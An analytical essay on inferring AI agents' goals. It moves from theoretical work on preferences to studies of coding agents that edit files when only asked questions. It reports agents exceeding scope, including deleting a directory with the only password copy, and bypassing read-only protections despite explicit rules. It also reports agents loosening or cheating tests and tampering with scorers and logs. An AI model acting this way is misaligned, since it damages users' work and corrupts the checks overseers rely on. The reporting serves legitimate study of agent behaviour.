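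Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a stronger result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. Let R be the agent's reward function and p its planner, meaning whatever turns goals into behaviour, good or bad. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to recover both. Several explanations fit a softbot that moves aips.tex and reports "/papers":

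- It plans well and wants to be certain where the file is now.
- It plans well and wants the file in /papers.
- It plans badly and wants to find out where the file was.
- It always picks the worst plan for its goal, and wants the file anywhere but /papers.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One is that the system plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what it does. Another is that it wants nothing and just behaves that way. The first is close to Hafner and colleagues' remark that any settled system has a target it meets perfectly.

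Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't be inferred from the behaviour itself, such as how competent the system is. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Someone who sees a stranger walk into a glass door assumes that he didn't see it, not that he meant to hit it. Such assumptions are less safe for a system that nobody has known for long. A softbot that fails to find a file may be trying to find it and doing so badly, or trying to move files and doing so well.

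### Changing the world and watching the response

An observer can get more evidence by intervening. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right over ice, where it may slip, towards a place where there is probably cheese. If the experimenter changes how slippery the ice is, or where the cheese is likely to be, and the mouse adapts its choice to suit, this is evidence that the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese. From many such interventions, the paper's algorithm identifies which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are goals.

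A similar test can distinguish two softbots that behave identically. One gets a reward for being certain where a file is now, and the other for learning where it was when the user asked. If moving the file takes more work than searching for it, both search. If the tester then makes moving the file easier than searching and lets both softbots adjust, the first starts moving the file and the second keeps searching.

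The adjustment matters because a softbot that plans for each request will respond at once, while one that learned a habit in training may continue it, and the tester then has to retrain it under the new conditions. In that case she learns as much about the training as about the original softbot. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to this test, because someone could still invent a strange planner to explain how the softbots responded. But that planner would have to respond to every change the tester makes as a competent mover or searcher would, so her choice of description would make little practical difference.

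Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They mainly criticise a measure related to the intervention test, by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system as more directed towards a goal the better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. If the mouse is in a maze with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it turns, every move is equally good at reaching the hole, so a mouse that wants to reach it behaves like one that wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this result applies to the black hole depends on how the modeller describes the mouse's choices.

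They also ask how an observer could tell wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese, or from wanting to stop being hungry. A second mouse makes this harder, since each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals aren't directly encoded in networks, although they allow that the classifiers may be to blame. That caveat is important because a network's weights can be rearranged without changing anything it does, which makes goals hard to find in raw weights. The probing work they criticise instead used activations, the signals inside a running network.

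Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a full list of a system's goals, but less serious for direction of fit, which is a coarser matter. The tester only needs to know whether the softbot will change the file's location when that becomes the easier way to answer, not whether it wants the file in /papers, certainty or a high score. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend a similar kind of test, which is to watch how behaviour changes under varying constraints in realistic simulations.

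A 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues helps distinguish a poor searcher from a good mover. The method is to measure what a system can do in controlled tests, then check whether it uses that ability on the task. If the softbot can search every directory when it has no other option, but moves the file when it can, incompetence at searching is no longer a good explanation for the move.

### Desires in a text file

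Some systems have their beliefs and desires written down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents can have both. A language agent is a program that combines a large language model, which generates text, with files that store observations, goals and plans. Their main examples are the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a "memory stream" of English sentences recording what it has observed. The language model picks out the important ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting residents and asking what activities they would like.

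Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the idea against the main philosophical theories of belief and desire. Dispositionalists hold that beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. The party planner meets these definitions. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour, and it is hard to make sense of the planner's conversations without supposing that it wants the party to happen. Representationalists require an internal representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour, and the sentences in the memory stream meet both conditions.

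On some theories, desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of getting it, so language agents have desires only if they can feel pleasure. Philosophers who define beliefs and desires by the details of human psychology may deny that language agents have either, because these agents are built so differently from people. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most theories favour their conclusion that language agents have both.

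Some theories give better grounds than others for saying which beliefs and desires an agent has. Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so the Jeffrey-Bolker problem returns. Doubling how likely the agent thinks an outcome is and halving how much it cares about that outcome leaves many of its dispositions unchanged. For interpretationists, there may be no fact about which of two equally good interpretations is correct, which is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's position. Representationalists can do better here because they can inspect the agent's stored representations. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, a plain sentence in the memory stream is the best candidate for a belief, and a sentence beginning "You desire that" is the best candidate for a desire.

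These words work like the labels "ask-if" and "achieve" in KQML, but only if the language model treats the two kinds of sentence differently. The Smallville agents also store their plans in the memory stream, next to their observations, and a plan doesn't have to contain the word "desire". Suppose the stream contains the line "There is a party at the café on Valentine's Day", and a neighbour tells the agent that nobody has organised one. The agent should correct the line if it is an observation, but start sending invitations if it is a plan.

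## Questions put to language-model agents

Some sentences in a Smallville agent's memory begin with "You desire that", but a coding agent has to work with whatever its user types. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running the files of a software project. Suppose its user types "Why is this test failing?", where a test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result. She may want an explanation, or she may want the agent to repair the code. English lets her leave that choice to the agent, whereas KQML made every sender choose between "ask-if" and "achieve".

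### Hearing a question as an order

The grammatical form of a request is a poor guide to whether the user wants a fact or a change. "Can you fix the login page?" is phrased as a question, but the user wants the page fixed. "Tell me why the login page is slow" is phrased as an order, but the user wants only information. Searle counts questions as directives, so an agent is right to treat "Why is this test failing?" as a request to do something. It still has to work out whether the user wants an answer that fits the code or a change that makes the code fit the user's wish.

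The context usually helps the agent tell whether a user wants a problem fixed or explained. A user who has been telling the agent what to build probably wants a fix, while one reviewing a colleague's work probably wants an explanation, and may want the code left alone so the colleague can see the problem.

When the context doesn't settle it, the costs of the two possible mistakes matter. Let p be the probability that the user wants a repair. If the agent repairs code that she only wanted explained, she loses u minutes finding and undoing the change. If it only explains when she wanted a repair, she loses w minutes telling it to go ahead. Repairing straight away costs her less on average only if

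p > u / (u + w).

If u is 5 minutes and w is half a minute, the agent should be at least 91% sure that the user wants a repair before it edits anything. If the user leaves it running overnight and it stops to ask, w is 8 hours, and the threshold drops to about 1%. The same sentence can therefore call for an explanation when the user is there to answer questions and a repair when the user is away. The threshold rises again if the edit might destroy something that nobody can restore.

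### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with an underspecified instruction should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. This suits the overnight case, in which nobody is there to ask.

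According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wants its model Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do.

A question can also have a false premise. If the test is passing, the right reply to "Why is this test failing?" is that it isn't. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec that, among other things, clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises.

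Most of this guidance covers how a model should act once it has taken a sentence as an instruction. If a model takes "Why is this page slow?" as an underspecified instruction to speed the page up, it could fill in the details sensibly, keep the side effects small and stay inside the project, and the user would still have a changed page that she didn't ask for. Anthropic's warning against interpreting requests too liberally applies here, but the model has to judge for itself which interpretation is too liberal.

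### Agents that edit when the user only asks

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, seem to be the only researchers so far to have isolated questions that agents take as orders. They took 100 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and cut each one off partway through. An "auditor" model then continued each session, playing the user for up to three more exchanges and making up plausible results for any command the tested model ran.

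In one of the three scenarios, the auditor asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as how to deploy the program or why some part of it was slow, and never asked for a change. A judge model then recorded whether the tested model had edited, created or deleted files while answering. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

The real sessions matter because models often recognise an invented scenario as a test and may behave differently in it. Lim and Neo had a judge pick the more realistic of two transcripts. It picked the continued sessions over genuine ones 42% of the time, about as often as it picked the original sessions (43%), but it picked scenarios that the auditor had invented from scratch only 29% of the time.

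In one session, the user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." The model overreached by making a change the user hadn't yet decided on, but it didn't invert the direction of fit. Implementing the change was a way of finding out whether it was feasible and didn't alter the answer, so the user still got a true answer to her question.

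Another user asked why the code carried on silently after an error instead of stopping, and whether that wouldn't create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files, adding a change that nobody had mentioned. It treated the questions as complaints, as Anscombe's shopper should if his wife asks why he bought margarine. In a third session, the user asked for a better way to handle some builds. The model's written reasoning included the line "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". After reasoning at length about the design, it edited the file.

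An inversion of fit would occur if an agent, asked whether a function can handle empty files, found that it couldn't, added the missing code and answered "Yes". Lim and Neo counted edits regardless of what the model told the user afterwards, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

The figures need some care for other reasons too. A person who checked ten of the judge's verdicts in this scenario disagreed with three. In all three, the model had changed only comments, documentation or notes, which the person didn't count as a real change. Lim and Neo kept the judge's count because their rule covered any edit. Weighted to the whole set of sessions, the check suggests that the person would have accepted only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, which would leave Kimi K3 with about 17 sessions instead of 31. Ten verdicts are too few for a firm estimate. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a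 relative of one of the tested models, served as both judge and auditor.

No one knows what the programmers would have wanted, either. Lim and Neo chose sessions in which the agent had written all the code, and people who work that way may ask "Why is this slow?" hoping the agent will make the program faster. The counts measure how often models changed files without a request, and some of those changes might have been welcome.

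Moonshot has reported that Kimi K3 is excessively proactive, especially when the user's intent is ambiguous, and suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. This is plausible, because if nearly every training task ends with a check on the finished code, training doesn't penalize a model for treating questions as instructions.

### Exceeding a request to act

Other studies measure how far agents go beyond a request for action. This is a different failure, because a user who asks an agent to tidy a directory does want something changed, but it shows how well models infer what the user has left unsaid. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four products on 500 such scenarios, in about 7,500 trials. In one scenario, the directory holds some rubbish, some project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live database. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet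 4.6, deleted everything in it.

They also wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in a block of text stating what the user had consented to. The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Code took actions the user had not authorized.

| Model running in Claude Code | Prompt states the scope | Prompt leaves the scope out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
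| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The models could mostly keep to written limits but were worse at working out unwritten ones. However, Qu and colleagues had picked these scenarios by hand. In the full set, where they also varied the prompt style, files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

The product the model ran in made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 went out of bounds in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask. An agent that asks doesn't have to infer the scope, or the direction of fit, from the wording. But each time it stops, it puts a burden on the user, which is w in the earlier formula.

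Lim and Neo found that a written rule doesn't always work. In another scenario, the user asked for a change to a file that turned out to be read-only. The three models got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, often by changing the file's permissions. The models may have mistaken the protection for a fault, so Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got round the protection in 13 sessions. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule in its reasoning and then looked for a way around it. Lim and Neo didn't try a rule of this kind in the scenario with questions, so it isn't known whether "answer only, change nothing" would bring Kimi K3's 31 sessions down to zero.

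A request to run something and report the result is closer to a question. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent has to run a function in an existing project and say what happened, or test it, without making needless changes to the project or the computer. The paper reports that agents made unnecessary changes to their computing environment, such as installing packages, in up to 53% of cases, with a language model judging which changes were necessary. The worst rate in tasks that asked for new code was 10%, so the high figure comes from the tasks about managing files or about running and testing code. Running someone else's code often requires some preparation, just as the softbot had to move into a directory before it could list its contents. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since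 replaced.

Do and colleagues argue that better prompts won't solve the problem, because the agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge. Their remedy, which combines written guidelines with purpose-built tools, cut misbehaviour by 52% for one agent and 32% for another. Because they introduced the two together, these figures don't show that the guidelines had no effect, and Qu and colleagues' results suggest that a clear statement of scope can help. An operator who wants only answers can also run the agent without write permission, provided the agent can't change that permission itself.

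### Tests as measuring instruments

When a test fails, the code does something other than what the test expects, and either may need to change. If a developer wrote the test first to specify what the code must do, the test works like the list that Anscombe's shopper carries, and a failure means that the code is wrong. Other tests record a program's previous output so that developers notice if it changes. When developers change the output on purpose, they correct the record, as the detective corrects his. A user who asks "Why is this test failing?" often wants to know whether the test or the code is at fault, and an agent that edits either one before answering has decided that for the user.

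Most tests are like the shopper's list, in that the code is supposed to be made to match them. They are also the user's main way of finding out whether her code works. Suppose she tells an agent to make the tests pass. Taken literally, this is an achievement goal, and the agent can meet it by deleting a test or loosening what it checks. The code is then as faulty as before, but the tests no longer detect the fault.

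Researchers can measure this by setting tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. The leading models of 2025 cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often. One reason may be that finding a way round a test takes skill, so the result doesn't show that stronger models care less about what the user wanted. The rate of cheating on impossible tasks also doesn't directly predict the rate on ordinary ones, where an honest solution exists and may be easier than cheating.

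Tampering with a test is easy to confuse with inversion of fit. If a user asks whether a function works and it doesn't, an agent doing either one changes something and then reports that the function works.

| What the agent does | Function when she asked | Function afterwards | Tests | What she hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and reports | Faulty | Faulty | Fail | "No", which is true |
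| Repairs the function, then reports | Faulty | Working | Pass | "Yes", which is true now but was false when she asked |
| Loosens the tests, then reports | Faulty | Faulty | Pass | "Yes", which is false |

The agent in the second row has inverted the fit by changing the fact the user asked about. In the third row, it has left that fact alone and corrupted the means of finding it out. Similarly, a helper asked how cold a room is can mislead by turning on the heating before reading the thermometer, or by warming the thermometer in his hand. The user in the second row at least has a working function. The user in the third is worse off than if she had no answer, because she now trusts a faulty one.

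The damage extends to honest results. Suppose the user thinks that the code is as likely to be right as wrong, and that her tests always pass correct code and catch nine faulty versions in ten. If the agent leaves the tests alone, a pass raises her confidence to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%.

If the agent loosens the tests in one out of every five cases where they would fail, faulty code passes 28% of the time instead of 10%, and a pass makes it only 78% likely that the code is correct. If it loosens them in every such case, that likelihood stays at 50% even after a pass. She can't tell from the word "passed" whether the agent loosens tests, so she should trust every pass it reports less.

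One remedy applies the idea behind "initially" to the tests rather than to the fact they measure. The user asks for code that passes the tests as they stood when she made the request, and checks it with a copy that the agent can't access, so editing the tests gains the agent nothing. She also has to allow for tests that were wrong from the start, which an honest agent should be free to point out. An agent can still write code that recognises the particular inputs in the tests and returns the expected results for them. The tests then no longer measure whether the code works on other inputs.

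Agents may also work together to interfere with the instrument. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found about the hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents spent days working out how to trick a test's scorer into accepting cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. This corrupts the instrument, as loosening a test does. But an agent that wants to trick a scorer usually has to learn how it works first. That is an information goal, and the agent can pursue it with the right direction of fit, though what it does to find out can still cause harm. An "initially" goal about the scorer would not rule out breaking into someone's computers to read the scorer's code, just as one about a safe's combination does not rule out a search that sets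 off the alarm.
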